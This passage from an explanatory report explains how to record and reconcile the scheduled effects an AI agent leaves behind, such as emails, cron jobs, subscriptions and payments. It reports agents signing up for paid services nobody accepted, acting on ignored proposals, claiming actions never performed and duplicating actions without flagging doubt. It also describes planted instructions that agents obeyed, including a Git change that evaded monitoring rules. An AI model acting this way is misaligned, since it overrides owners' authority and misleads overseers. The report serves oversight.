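Monitoring the operating system solves only part of this problem. Bühler and colleagues run an agent in an isolated virtual machine and record the system calls (requests to the operating system) made by the agent and every process it starts. Recording stops when the run ends. To test their security rules, they planted harmful instructions of five types. The agent carried them out in 18 of 25 runs, and the rules caught 14 of those. The four they missed all involved the same script, which added an address to the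 settings of Git, a program for managing versions of code. The agent might later send code to that address, but nothing left the machine during the run, and the rules allow changes inside the agent's own folder.

The rules missed the action in these runs because they react when an action crosses a boundary, and this one would have crossed it only later. Four runs of one script don't give a general detection rate. Bühler and colleagues note that a custom rule could flag new Git addresses. Their existing rules against changing files outside the agent's folder would probably flag the shop's new cron line on Monday, because the cron table is a system file. The alert would report the change to the file, but a person would still have to work out what will run and when.

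Matching the report to the agent afterwards by time is risky. In *ExecWeave*, Wong and Chen (2026) built a tool that relates what an agent reported to what the machine did. They warn that a logged command doesn't prove that the process ran, and that matching the two records by timestamp is unsafe when several things run at once. Their tool links a command to a process only if exactly one process fits it within a limited time window. In their tests, it made no link when it found several candidates, but it could link the wrong process when evidence was missing. For the weekday report, the window would have to stretch from Monday morning to Tuesday at 06:00, and a server starts a great many processes in that time.

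Wong and Chen also say that local monitoring cannot capture remote execution. On Thursday at 09:00 the mail provider sends 1,200 emails without contacting the shop's server, so even a complete recording of the server would not show them.

### Past runs and future runs

A reader who opens the wrong scheduler record can miss jobs that have not run yet. OpenClaw's task list left out scheduled jobs until they ran, and none of its seven statuses, such as "queued" and "succeeded", meant "waiting for its date". OpenClaw has since removed this list, and OpenClaw's *Automation* directs users to run history, which also lists only past runs.

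Logs can also expire before the effect happens. If a scheduled run in OpenClaw had signed the shop up for the trial on 7 December, the run's history would have expired seven days later, on the 14th, a week before the first charge.

### How AgentLoupe labels files

Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, tackle the missing link between an agent and a process that runs later. Their tool ties a label to each file the agent writes, so that the label is still available when an unrelated program uses the file. It relies on eBPF, a Linux feature that lets small programs run inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, without modifying it. If the shop's agent runs on the server, the weekday report would go through these steps:

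1. On Monday the agent's software sends the owner's request to the language model over an encrypted connection. AgentLoupe reads the text at the encryption library, before encryption, and uses keywords to recognise it as a prompt.
2. AgentLoupe gives the request a new number, say 41, and attaches it to the thread (the strand of the program) that sent it.
3. Processes that the agent starts inherit the number. When they write the report script and the new line in the cron table, AgentLoupe stores 41 against both files.
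4. At 06:00 on Tuesday cron reads the table and starts the script. A process that opens or executes a labelled file takes over its number.
5. If the report then writes a file or opens a network connection, AgentLoupe records 41 there too. The owner can look up 41 and trace Tuesday's report to Monday's request.

The method uses no time window, so it works the same whether the delay is a day or a month. The labels are in the kernel's memory, indexed by file, and the files do not change. Each new independent prompt gets its own number. If the prompt draws on a labelled file from earlier work, AgentLoupe records a cross-reference, which keeps separate requests from merging into one long chain.

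Bao and colleagues measured how much the tool slowed Claude Code on three tasks, averaging five runs of each. It added 4.5% to the time for studying a code repository, 8.0% for writing a small program and 7.7% for compiling software. Without label passing, it added at most 3.1%. The small differences are partly noise, since there were only five runs and the monitored version finished slightly faster than the unmonitored one in one comparison. The slowdown still seems small enough for ordinary use.

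There is less evidence that the links are reliable. It comes from two case studies of staged attacks, although the labels work the same way for a harmless report. In one, a cron job ran an hour after the agent installed it, and AgentLoupe preserved the path from the user's request to the job's network connection. In the other, one session wrote a file of instructions that changed what a later session did, and AgentLoupe connected the two sessions through the file. Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight, an earlier tool, could not have made either link because it follows only the agent's own processes and matches events by how close together in time they happen. This is a reasonable inference from AgentSight's design, but they leave a side-by-side test to future work.

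Bao and colleagues also have not measured how often labels spread too far or go missing. Labels could spread too far through cron, where a single long-running process reads the tables for all jobs. If that process picked up label 41 from the shop's table, it might pass the label to a backup job that the owner set up years ago, and the backup would then look like the agent's work. Labels could go missing after a restart, which clears the kernel's memory, because Bao and colleagues describe no way of restoring them. If the server rebooted on Monday night, Tuesday's report would probably run without a label.

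AgentLoupe also needs the agent and the job to be on the same machine. If the agent runs on the owner's laptop and logs in to the server remotely, the laptop sends the requests to the model, so a copy of AgentLoupe on the server can't number them. For the same reason, it can't follow the email, the post, the subscription or the standing order. It could link request 41 to a connection with the mail provider on Monday, but not to Thursday's mailing, which the provider's computers send.

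Even for the weekday report, AgentLoupe works backwards from something that has happened. On Monday at 10:40, it could show the owner that the request had led to a change in the cron table. It would link a report to that request only after the first report ran at 06:00 on Tuesday.

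## What should a record say about an effect still to come?

At 10:40 on Monday the owner needs one entry for each pending effect, written before any of them happens. Some schedulers store part of such an entry. ragweld, a software project that runs scheduled tasks for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, gives an example file with an identifier, a name, a prompt, a status, a project folder and a schedule that runs the task every four hours. The file shows what the agent will do and when, but it doesn't give an end date, a cost, or the name of anyone who requested the task or looks after it. ragweld's installer requires only the schedule.

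A complete entry needs fourteen fields, which cover what will happen, when, on whose authority, how to stop it and how good the evidence is.

### What will happen, and who will do it

The entry should begin by describing the effect as the people affected will experience it, for example "the merchant charges the shop $49 a month from 21 December".

The holder's name shows the owner where to look, and the holder's identifier shows which item to look for. If a retry has left two identical newsletters in the mail provider's list, only the identifier distinguishes the one the agent knew about from the duplicate. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and permissions over long periods, also recommends that each outside effect carry a reference back to the records that justified it. If the owner later learned that the customer list was out of date, they could use those references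 to list the effects to correct. Most corrections would be manual, since only 27 of the 435 works in the survey offer any way to roll back changes.

The content field should show whether the content is fixed or an instruction, and include a copy of the fixed content or the whole prompt for the instruction. OpenAI advises Codex users that prompts for repeated wake-ups should cover what to do each time, how to decide whether anything is worth reporting, and when to stop or ask the user. Scheduled Codex runs are unattended, and with full access enabled they can change files, run commands and use the network without asking. The entry for an instruction should therefore list what the future run is allowed to do, such as open the customer list.

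The cost field should give the amount paid each time the effect occurs and name whoever can change that amount. The merchant can raise the $49 charge, but only the owner can change the $300 standing order.

### When it happens and when it ends

The trigger and the next firing time need separate fields because a date often exposes a mistake in a rule. Few owners would spot the error in `0 6 1 * 1-5`, a schedule meant to produce a report on the first of each month, but most would notice if the next firing were 8 December instead of 1 January. If the trigger is an event, the next firing time field should contain the condition and the words "date unknown".

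A time also needs a zone. *Internet Calendaring and Scheduling Core Object Specification (iCalendar)* (Desruisseaux, 2009) defines the standard format in which calendar programs exchange events, including three ways to write a time. A time in UTC and a local time with a named zone both refer to one moment. A local time without a zone is "floating", so 09:00 means nine o'clock wherever the reader is. Floating times suit a daily lunch break, but if a newsletter due at 09:00 UTC were recorded only as "09:00", an owner travelling in Tokyo who read that as local time would expect it nine hours too early.

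The end field should contain a date, a number of firings or the word "none", because a blank could mean either that the effect has no end or that the agent forgot to check. It also helps to name an event that would make the effect pointless. *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (2026) draws lessons from an earlier robot toolkit that could hold a request to bring a bottle to Bob until it had located him, but generally could not recognise that a task had become unnecessary. The paper recommends keeping a record, separate from the robot's changing plans, of the events that justify completing, cancelling or expiring each task. For the weekday report, the field could read "none; pointless if the shop drops the newsletter".

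### Who authorised it and who looks after it

A record of who authorised an effect needs more than the user's name, because agents often suggest things that users never answer. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell silence from agreement. It uses pairs of conversation histories that differ only in whether the user accepted or ignored the agent's proposal. The agent then faces an event to which the proposal applies. To score on a pair, it must act where the user agreed and ask for confirmation where the user did not. The full benchmark has 160 scenarios and 800 test instances, including some in which the user later revised the arrangement or limited it to certain situations.

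Across four models, each with and without several memory systems, no combination got more than 23% of the pairs right. Giving the models more information about the proposals often made the results worse. When Qwen3.8-Flash, with a memory system called Mem0, also received the text of the agent's proposals, it acted on ignored proposals in 53% of cases instead of 26%. But when the models received both the proposals and a note on whether the user had accepted them, Qwen's share of correct pairs rose from 9% to 34% and DeepSeek-Flash's from 7% to 41%, though Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite stayed near zero. All four models are lighter versions of their makers' products, so the largest models may do better.

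These results suggest that the field should list separately what the user asked for, what the user accepted and what the agent chose alone, along with any limits. For the design tool, the field would read "agent's choice; nobody accepted $49 a month". A later agent that read only "design tool subscription, newsletter project" might assume that the owner wanted the subscription.

The person responsible for an effect may not be the one who authorised it. The tianpan.co post on forgotten recurring tasks says that a cron line written by an employee has a trail, because a manager inherits the work when the employee leaves. The post adds that an agent has no manager or team, so the only link is the user who made the request, who may not remember asking. The entry should name the responsible person and, in a larger organisation, a role that takes over if that person leaves.

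The notices field should contain the address where warnings and errors will arrive. According to the Linux manual's *crontab(5)* page, cron mails a job's output to the owner of the cron table unless the MAILTO variable names another address, and an empty MAILTO turns the mail off. If the agent has its own user account on the server, error messages from the weekday report may pile up in a mailbox that nobody opens.

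### How to stop it, and how good the evidence is

"How to cancel" should give the exact steps, because a careless instruction can do damage. On Unix-like systems, the standard command for managing cron tables is `crontab`, and according to its page in the POSIX Programmer's Manual, `crontab -r` removes the user's whole table. An owner who ran it to stop the weekday report would also delete every other job in the table, such as a nightly backup. The safe instruction is to open the table with `crontab -e` and delete only the report's line.

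If the cancel-by time is uncertain, the entry should use the earliest plausible time. For the trial, that is Sunday 20 December at 10:25 UTC, which allows for terms that require 24 hours' notice.

The state field goes out of date even if nobody edits the entry. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tests whether agents allow for this by giving them a stored record of an event, a follow-up question from the user and a clock. Before the event date, the agent should treat the event as upcoming. Afterwards it should treat it as "passed-unresolved", because the record is still accurate as history but doesn't show whether the event took place, was moved or was cancelled. Similarly, if an entry was marked "armed" on Monday, a reader at noon on Thursday can't tell from it whether the newsletter is still waiting or has gone out. The entry should include the time the state was last checked, and once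 the firing time has passed without news from the holder, the reader should treat the state as unknown.

How the entry was confirmed matters because an agent can report an arrangement that doesn't exist. *Empty Commitments* (2026), a benchmark on promises by agents, sorts replies to requests such as "Send me a summary of this thread tomorrow morning." A reply counts as a false claim if the agent says it has completed a lasting action but no tool call performed that action. It is "unanchored" if the agent could have kept its promise with a tool call but never made one, and "anchored" if the agent made the necessary call. An entry supported only by the agent's own statement should not count as armed.

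Even when a call was really made, its outcome can be uncertain. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a reply that confirms a settled result from one that only acknowledges receipt. The field should therefore contain the evidence and its time, for example "read in the provider's list of scheduled emails, 10:38", so that anyone checking the entry later can judge how far to trust it.

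### The shop's five entries

The table below shows the record at 10:40. All the details are invented, including the identifiers and check times. In this example, the owner's request named the email, the post, the report and the $300 payment but left the choice of design tool to the agent, which signed up for the trial with its own mailbox.

| Field | Email | Post | Weekday report | Design tool | Standing order |
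|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What will happen | 1,200 customers receive the newsletter | The launch post appears on the shop's account | The server emails a report | The merchant charges the shop's card | The bank pays the payee |
| Holder and identifier | Mail provider, message 4471 | Social network, post 2093 | Shop's server, one line in the cron table of user `shop` | Merchant, account S-310 | Bank, order 118 |
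| Trigger | Set time | Set time | `0 6 * * 1-5` | Nobody cancels the trial; then monthly | First of each month |
| Next firing | Thu 10 Dec 2026, 09:00 UTC | Thu 10 Dec 2026, 09:00 UTC | Tue 8 Dec 2026, 06:00 UTC | Mon 21 Dec 2026, hour unconfirmed | Fri 1 Jan 2027; may leave Mon 4 Jan |
| End | After one firing | After one firing | None | None | None |
| Content | Fixed text; the linked price list can change | Fixed text | Fixed command; figures vary | Charge under the merchant's terms | Fixed payment |
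| Cost per firing | $0 | $0 | $0 | $49; merchant can raise it | $300; only the owner can change it |
| Authorised by | Owner's request | Owner's request | Owner's request; no end discussed | Agent's choice; nobody accepted $49 a month | Owner's request; no end discussed |
| How to cancel | Provider's list of scheduled emails | Network's list of scheduled posts | Delete the line with `crontab -e` | Merchant's account page | Bank's list of standing orders |
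| Cancel by | Thu 10 Dec, before 09:00 UTC | Thu 10 Dec, before 09:00 UTC | Before 06:00 UTC on any weekday | Sun 20 Dec, 10:25 UTC | Thu 31 Dec, bank's cut-off time |
| Notices go to | Shop's inbox | Shop's account | Server mailbox of user `shop` | Agent's mailbox | Owner's banking app |
| Responsible | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner |
| State at 10:40 | Armed | Armed | Armed | Armed | Armed |
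| Confirmed by | Provider's list, 10:38 | Network's reply, 10:15 | `crontab -l`, 10:38 | Welcome page, 10:25; renewal not checked | Bank's reference number, 10:31 |

The design tool column is the weakest because nobody accepted the price, nobody reads the notices and the agent never confirmed the renewal date. An owner who sees those cells on Monday has almost two weeks to decide whether to keep the subscription.

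Seventy cells are too many for a closing message. The agent could store the full record and report only the effect, when it will next happen, its cost and the deadline for cancelling. For the trial, one sentence would be enough: "The design tool will charge $49 a month from 21 December unless you cancel by 10:25 UTC on Sunday 20 December."

### Writing repetition exactly

The cron expression in the table doesn't include a time zone or an end date. In the version of cron described in the Linux manual, the table's owner can set the time zone in a separate variable, CRON_TZ, so an entry that copied only the line for the report would omit it.

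iCalendar can express all of this in two lines. `DTSTART` contains the first occurrence, and `RRULE`, the recurrence rule, describes the repetition. The shop's three recurring effects look like this:

| Effect | First occurrence | Recurrence rule |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday report | `DTSTART:20261208T060000Z` | `RRULE:FREQ=WEEKLY;BYDAY=MO,TU,WE,TH,FR` |
| Design tool | `DTSTART;VALUE=DATE:20261221` | `RRULE:FREQ=MONTHLY` |
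| Standing order | `DTSTART;VALUE=DATE:20270101` | `RRULE:FREQ=MONTHLY` |

`FREQ` is the only compulsory part of a rule. The `Z` after the report's time means UTC. The monthly rules don't need a day of the month, because a calendar program takes it from the first occurrence. That first occurrence must fit the rule. If an agent sets up a standing order on 7 December for the first of each month, and enters 7 December as the start of the rule, the standard leaves the result undefined.

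A rule can set its end with either `UNTIL`, which gives a last date, or `COUNT`, which gives a number of occurrences, but not both. According to Desruisseaux, a rule with neither repeats forever. All three rules above have neither, and nor does the four-hourly rule in ragweld's example, so they all repeat forever.

End dates are easy to get wrong by a day. *Recurrence Rule*, a web copy of the standard's examples, includes a 09:00 event that repeats daily "until December 24, 1997" in New York. The event last occurs on the 23rd, because the `UNTIL` value is midnight UTC at the start of the 24th. If the owner wanted the weekday report to run through 31 March 2027, `UNTIL=20270331T000000Z` would stop it after 81 reports, and `UNTIL=20270331T060000Z` would include the 82nd.

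Translating between cron and iCalendar can also change a schedule's meaning. In iCalendar, a monthly rule with `BYMONTHDAY=13` and `BYDAY=FR` matches only Fridays that fall on the 13th, but the similar-looking cron line `0 9 13 * 5` runs on every 13th and every Friday. In cron's hour field, `*/5` matches 00:00, 05:00, 10:00, 15:00 and 20:00, then restarts at midnight, only four hours later. An iCalendar rule with `FREQ=HOURLY;INTERVAL=5` keeps the five-hour spacing across midnight. ragweld recommends intervals that divide evenly into 24 hours, which avoids this second problem.

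A monthly rule can also miscount charges that fall at the end of the month. iCalendar skips dates that don't exist, so an event on the 31st doesn't occur in shorter months, as CalConnect (2006), an association of calendar software makers, confirms. Many billing systems charge on the last day of a short month instead. If the trial had converted on 31 December, a plain monthly rule would give three charges by 31 March, but the merchant would probably make four. For such a merchant, the rule should use `BYMONTHDAY=-1`, which means the last day of the month.

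The notation should describe what the holder will do, even when the owner would prefer something else. iCalendar can remove a public holiday with an exception date, but cron will send the report on Christmas Day, so the entry should not exclude it. For the standing order, an exception for 1 January and an extra date of 4 January would match a bank that moves the payment to the next working day. The entry should also follow the holder's time zone. *Recurrence Rule* recommends local time with a named zone for most repeating events, so that they stay at the same hour when the clocks change. But the shop's server uses UTC, so an entry for 06:00 London time would be an hour off for the last three reports in March.

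iCalendar also has a to-do item with a due time and a status, which suits the cancel-by field. The agent could add "Decide whether to keep the design tool" to the owner's calendar, due on 20 December at 10:25 UTC. The status still needs upkeep. One of the to-do examples in Desruisseaux's standard has a completion date of 7 July 2007, yet its status is still "NEEDS-ACTION".

### The cost if nobody intervenes

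With the next firing, the repetition and the cost per firing in the record, the owner can work out what will happen if everyone does nothing. Let *N*(*T*) be the number of times an effect fires after the record's date, up to and including date *T*, and let *c* be its cost per firing. The total for all effects is

*C*(*T*) = Σ *N*(*T*) × *c*

For *T* = 31 March 2027, the sum is:

| Effect | Firings | Cost per firing | Cost |
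|---|---|---|---|
| Email to customers | 1 | $0 | $0 |
| Social media post | 1 | $0 | $0 |
| Weekday report | 82 | $0 | $0 |
| Design tool | 4 (21 December, January, February and March) | $49 | $196 |
| Standing order | 3 (January, February and March) | $300 | $900 |
| Total | | | $1,096 |

The 82 reports consist of 18 in December, 21 in January, 20 in February and 23 in March. They cost almost nothing, but the owner should still see the number, because whoever receives 82 emails has to take the time to read them or will learn to ignore them.

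A cost near zero can also add up if the effect recurs often. Suppose an agent's software wakes it every 30 minutes, and each check costs two cents in model use. From 8 December through 31 March, the 5,472 checks would cost $109.44, more than half the cost of the design tool.

The result depends on *T*. Moving the date one day later, to 1 April, adds another standing order and brings the total to $1,396. Over a full year, to 7 December 2027, there are twelve charges of each kind, and the total is $4,188. Without a *T*, the sum is undefined, because the two payments have no end date and add $349 every month. Chen, whose insurance scheme prices each action an agent takes, also fixes a final date and an assumption about what happens after the action before calculating any loss. The shop's sum assumes that nobody intervenes and prices stay the same. It is sensible to set *T* to the next date on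 which a person will actually review the record, and to give the yearly figure beside it.

### Allowing for cancellation

The owner might well cancel something before March. Suppose that before each firing there is a chance *p* that somebody cancels the effect for good. The first charge then happens with probability 1 − *p*, the one after it with probability (1 − *p*)², and so on. The expected cost of an effect that could fire *N* times is

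*c* × [(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)² + … + (1 − *p*)ᴺ]

With a 10% chance, the design tool's expected number of charges by 31 March falls from 4 to about 3.1, and its expected cost from $196 to about $152. For an effect with no end date, the sum in brackets approaches (1 − *p*)/*p*, which is finite as long as *p* is above zero. Applied to both payments together, the formula gives:

| Chance of cancelling before each firing | Expected cost to 31 March 2027 | Expected cost with no end date |
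|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1,096 | Unlimited |
| 1% | $1,073 | $34,551 |
| 5% | $986 | $6,631 |
| 10% | $883 | $3,141 |

Nobody knows whether the right cancellation probability for a small shop is 1% or 5%. Over four months the difference is less than $90, so a rough guess does little harm. With no end date, the two probabilities give answers that differ fivefold. A probability of cancellation therefore can't replace a stated *T*.

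A constant chance is also unrealistic. An owner who knows about the trial will probably cancel it before the first charge or keep it on purpose, and one who doesn't know may pay for years. If the owner is equally likely to know or not know, and would cancel in time if they knew, the expected cost of the design tool to 31 March is $98, although the shop will pay either $0 or $196.

Showing only the reduced figure also gives the owner less reason to read the record, and the chance of cancellation depends partly on whether they do. The record should therefore lead with the full $1,096. The expected cost is better kept for budgeting across many such effects, where differences between expected and actual costs average out.

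### Planned steps in scientific workflows

Scientists have long kept records of planned work next to records of finished work. In research computing, "provenance" means the history of a result, such as a chart or a processed data set. Braganholo, in *Provenance*, defines prospective provenance as the specification of a task, meaning the steps someone must follow to produce the result. Retrospective provenance is a detailed log of the steps that ran, including their data and computing environment. Tools such as noWorkflow record how a script ran. In *Linking Prospective and Retrospective Provenance in Scripts*, Dey, Belhajjame and colleagues (2015) worked on connecting such logs to the planned steps.

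For the weekday report, the script and its schedule are the recipe, and each morning's run adds to the log. Comparing the two reveals missed runs, which leave no log entries of their own. If 18 reports were scheduled for December and the log contains 17, one run is missing. A reference from each run to its plan would also connect Tuesday's report with Monday's request.

A recipe is a poor model for the other four effects. Goldfarb and Jeffery's *Introduction to Provenance* describes prospective provenance as an abstract description, usually without a concrete instance. A recipe for the newsletter might read "send the newsletter to all customers", without specifying Thursday, the provider or the 1,200 addresses. A recipe has no effect until somebody decides to use it, so scientists have had little need for a cancel-by time, but the shop's effects will happen unless somebody stops them. The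 recipe for the $49 charge also belongs to the merchant, so the shop can copy only the terms it was shown.

### Encumbrances and commitments in accounting

Public-sector accountants handle a similar problem with money that an office has promised but not yet paid. Many US state and local governments record an encumbrance when an office places an order, which reserves part of the budget before any money moves. When the goods and the invoice arrive, the accountant removes the encumbrance and records the actual expenditure. The money still available is the budget minus expenditures and remaining encumbrances.

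Suppose the shop has a budget of $2,000 up to 31 March. Reserving the $1,096 on 7 December leaves $904 available. When the merchant charges $49 on 21 December, expenditure rises to $49 and encumbrances fall to $1,047, so the available amount stays at $904. If the price had risen to $59, the available amount would have fallen by $10, which the owner could notice. The method also requires every reserved amount to end as a payment or a release, much as a pending effect should end as fired, cancelled or expired.

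It works less well for effects that agents leave behind, because an encumbrance normally starts with an order for a known amount. The design tool order was for $0, and neither monthly payment has a total until somebody chooses a *T*. The system also has no way to record an email with a wrong price or a post that goes out at a bad time.

Companies more often speak of commitments, contracts that bind them to future payments. Accounting rules generally keep these off the balance sheet until the other side delivers, though companies must disclose some in the notes to their accounts. A commitment is what a company must pay, which can differ widely from what it will pay if nobody acts. On 7 December the shop can still leave the trial for free, so its commitment for the design tool is zero, while the record shows $196 by the end of March. For the standing order, the commitment can be the larger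 amount. If the $300 is rent under a two-year lease, the shop's commitment is $7,200, and cancelling the order at the bank would stop the payments, but the shop would still owe the rent.

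## How can the record be checked and kept up to date?

When the server sends its first report at 06:00 on Tuesday, the shop's record goes out of date because it still gives Tuesday as the next firing. Two more entries go out of date on Thursday, when the email and the post go out. The record may also have been wrong from the start if the agent missed something on Monday. Reconciliation deals with both problems by comparing the record with what the holders list as pending, much as a bookkeeper checks a ledger against a bank statement.

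### Comparing the lists before and after

1. Before the session, save a list of everything pending at each holder the agent may use.
2. After the session, list the same holders again, and add any others the agent dealt with.
3. Subtract the old lists from the new ones. Whatever remains appeared during the session.
4. Match each remaining item to an entry in the record, by identifier if possible and otherwise by content and time.
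5. Mark an item without an entry as "unclaimed", and an entry without an item as "unconfirmed".

Let *B* be the set of items pending before the session, *A* the set pending after it and *R* the set in the record. The unclaimed items are (*A* \ *B*) \ *R* and the unconfirmed entries are *R* \ *A*, where "\" means "without". Items in both *A* and *B* also need checking, because the agent may have edited them. Ordinary code can list the items and subtract the sets. This is safer than asking the agent to check itself, since most of the agents that duplicated an action in Li's experiments reported no uncertainty about it.

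Suppose the timeout described earlier left the newsletter scheduled twice. At 10:38 the agent looked up message 4471 by its identifier and found it, which confirmed the entry but could not reveal a second message. Comparing full lists would reveal the duplicate. The older items in this table are invented too.

| Holder | Pending at 09:55 | Pending at 10:45 | In the record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
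| Mail provider | Nothing | Messages 4471 and 4472, with the same text and hour | 4471 | 4471 confirmed, 4472 unclaimed |
| Social network | Post 2088, a holiday greeting | Posts 2088 and 2093 | 2093 | Confirmed |
| Shop's server | Nightly backup | Nightly backup and weekday report | Weekday report | Confirmed |
| Merchant | No account | Account S-310, next charge 21 December | S-310, $49 a month from 21 December | Date confirmed, hour still unknown |
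| Bank | Order 97, insurance | Orders 97 and 118 | 118 | Confirmed |

The owner can delete message 4472 on Monday and avoid apologising to 1,200 customers on Thursday. The greeting, the backup and the insurance payment would also look like things the agent might have left behind if there were no 09:55 lists.

The subtraction doesn't prove who created an item. A post that a colleague scheduled at 10:15 would also appear as unclaimed, and only its creation time or the account behind it could show who created it. An effect that the agent set up at 10:05 and that happened at 10:30 would be on neither list.

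The merchant is the hardest holder to cover, because the shop had no account there before the session and nobody could have listed it in advance. The owner has to find holders like this from traces such as a submitted form in the log of tool calls, a welcome message in the agent's mailbox, or a card check on the bank account. So even a reconciliation with nothing left over covers only the holders somebody thought to include.

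### Which holders provide a list?

On the server, `crontab -l` prints only the current user's cron table. If the agent works under its own user account, the owner won't see the weekday report when running this command from theirs. Jobs can also be scheduled in system-wide cron files or in the timers of systemd, the program that manages services on most Linux machines, so a full check has to include those.

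Messaging services differ a lot in what they reveal. Slack's *chat.scheduledMessages.list method* describes a request that returns each message's identifier, channel, text, creation time and posting time, which is everything the matching step needs. But it returns only messages that a program scheduled with the same token (the credential it uses to log in), and none that a person scheduled in the Slack app. The app, in turn, seems to leave out messages that programs scheduled. In a thread that heidih (2022) opened on Zapier's community forum, another user scheduled a message through Slack's programming interface, and Slack sent it on time but never showed it in the app's list. If Slack hasn't changed this since, a colleague who opens the app won't see the messages the agent has scheduled. A checking program with its own token won't see them either, so the check has to use the agent's token.

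Zulip, an open-source chat program, is simpler to check. According to Zulip's *Get scheduled messages*, one request returns all of the current user's undelivered scheduled messages. *List scheduled messages*, from the online office Roam, describes a list that includes only messages scheduled with the credential that requests it, as in Slack. Sent and cancelled messages both drop off Roam's list, so someone who finds it empty on Friday has to look in the conversation itself to see whether Thursday's message went out.

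Some email services do not give programs a proper list of scheduled messages. According to *How can I identify scheduled emails from Gmail UI*, a help page from Nylas, which sells email software to developers, a program can recognise a scheduled message in Gmail only by searching for `in:scheduled`. An undated forum answer reposted by coderapp also says that nothing in the message data marks a message as scheduled. A program that reads the mailbox without that search could count a newsletter scheduled for Thursday as already sent.

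Pending emails are even harder to list in Microsoft's mail. PnP, a community that publishes sample scripts for Microsoft 365, shows how a program can delay an email by setting a property that has no ordinary field in Microsoft's programming interface. According to an old help page by Rahamim, *Why do I have Exceed Messages in the Outlook Drafts folder?*, queued messages are kept among the drafts, so a program would probably have to search the drafts for that property to build a list. Outlook sends a message immediately if the chosen time has already passed, according to Microsoft's *PidTagDeferredSendTime Canonical Property*. An agent that typed 7 December instead of 10 December would therefore have sent the newsletter on Monday morning, and the list of pending items would be empty.

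Matching by identifier can also fail after a message goes out. Microsoft warns that identifiers may change when a message moves between folders. It offers "immutable" identifiers, but even those change when a draft is sent. On Thursday afternoon the owner may have to match the record to a message in the sent folder by subject, recipients and time.

For subscriptions, the merchant holds the useful list. Stripe, which handles billing for many merchants, can preview a subscription's next invoice, but only with the merchant's key, so the customer sees whatever the merchant displays on an account page. Banks usually show standing orders in their apps. In the UK, open banking also lets an authorised program read an account's standing orders, direct debits and scheduled payments, but none of these would include the $49 charge.

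A listed effect may still not happen. For example, Slack warns in its documentation for scheduling messages that a bug prevents a message from posting if the program has attached a certain kind of extra data to it.

### When an item is missing

Suppose the agent's request to schedule the newsletter times out, and the mail provider's list shows no newsletter. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) describes three situations that produce this evidence. The outcome of a retry depends on which situation occurred and on whether the agent reuses the original request's idempotency key.

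| What happened to the original request | Retry with the original key | Retry with another key or none | No retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| It failed | One newsletter | One newsletter | None |
| It is still on its way | One | Two | One |
| It arrived, but the list is behind | One | Two | One |

The last two rows involve different delays. In a worked-out model of recovery, Zhu and colleagues distinguish when a service commits an effect from when a query can see it. They also distinguish an answer's accuracy from its finality, since a list can be correct about the present while an older request is still in transit.

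If the provider guarantees limits on both delays, the agent can work out when an empty list would show that the request had failed. Let *t* be the time of the request, Δ the longest time the request can take to commit, and *λ* the longest time the list can then take to show it. The agent should check the list after *t* + Δ + *λ*. If the request was made at 10:20, with a 15-minute limit on commitment and a two-minute lag, that time is 10:37. A list without the newsletter at 10:38 would show that the request had failed. Li notes that few services document Δ, and none of the simulated services in his experiments did. Zhu and colleagues' software keeps a request with an unknown delay open however long it waits, and the shop's record should likewise keep such a request marked "unknown".

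Liu and colleagues turn this into a rule for retries. Let *W* be the set of situations that fit what the agent has seen and what the service guarantees. A retry is justified if

the original key still protects the request, or, for every *w* in *W*, the original attempt has ended and left no effect.

The rule ignores probability. Even if the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the request failed, a retry without a key is unjustified, because one situation in *W* leads to a second newsletter. This standard may be stricter than anyone needs for a weekly reminder, but it seems right for 1,200 customers or a payment, especially as the agent can tell the owner about the doubt and the owner has until Thursday to resolve it.

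The key protects a retry only if the agent attached it to the original request, the retry has the same contents, and the service still has the key on file. Services delete keys after a while, and the one in Liu and colleagues' test promised to keep them for 24 hours. With a service like that, the agent could safely repeat Monday's 10:20 request that afternoon but not on Wednesday.

Experiments confirm that the risk of duplicates depends heavily on the service. In *UndoBench* (2026), blind retries after a lost acknowledgement produced a duplicate in all 400 trials on tasks where the service had no protection, but none on one database task, because the database rejected a second identical change. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that a program that checks the outside state before allowing a retry significantly reduced duplicates in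 every setting tested, though, as Li found, such a check misses requests still on their way. In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), interfaces that told the agent what a repeat would do cut duplicates by 57 percentage points.

The wording of such information can strongly affect a model's choices. Liu and colleagues gave OpenAI models a valid key, clearly stated rules and, in some versions, a useless extra key. Without the extra key, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the valid key in all 40 decisions. When the prompt listed the extra key as a "Candidate recovery key", Luna chose the valid key in only 10, retried with the wrong key in 11 and left the matter unresolved in 19. Two other GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. The test covered four software tasks with a few researcher-chosen phrasings, so it is weak evidence about everyday use, but it is a reason to keep only the original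 key in a record's entry and to label it plainly.

Zhu and colleagues compared ways of choosing the next step in 37 synthetic cases. A simple set of rules, which looks for evidence, waits if necessary and acts only when that is safe, reached the goal in 30 cases, 28 of them with proof. An elaborate planner got the same results but took 9.5 seconds of computing, compared with 0.13 seconds for the rules. In one of the two cases without proof, the effect had happened but the service offered no way to look it up. Some entries in a real record will stay "unknown" for the same reason, even though nothing is wrong. The software in these tests also had a full list of possible outcomes for every request, which no mail provider supplies, so real cases will be harder.

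Deleting a duplicate can go wrong too. Zhu and colleagues observe that a timeout during an undo creates the same uncertainty, so the owner should list the emails again after deleting one. The last check should also leave enough time to delete a message. Slack, for example, doesn't allow deletion within 60 seconds of a message's scheduled posting time.

If the agent has to leave the question to a person, Zhu and colleagues recommend that it hand over the requests it made, the effects it knows of, the possibilities still open, the remaining work, the permitted next steps and the resources used. For the newsletter, a note could read: "Requests sent at 10:20 and 10:21. One email visible at 10:25; a second may appear. Do not send again. Check the provider's list at 16:00 and delete any extra."

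### Updating the record after each firing

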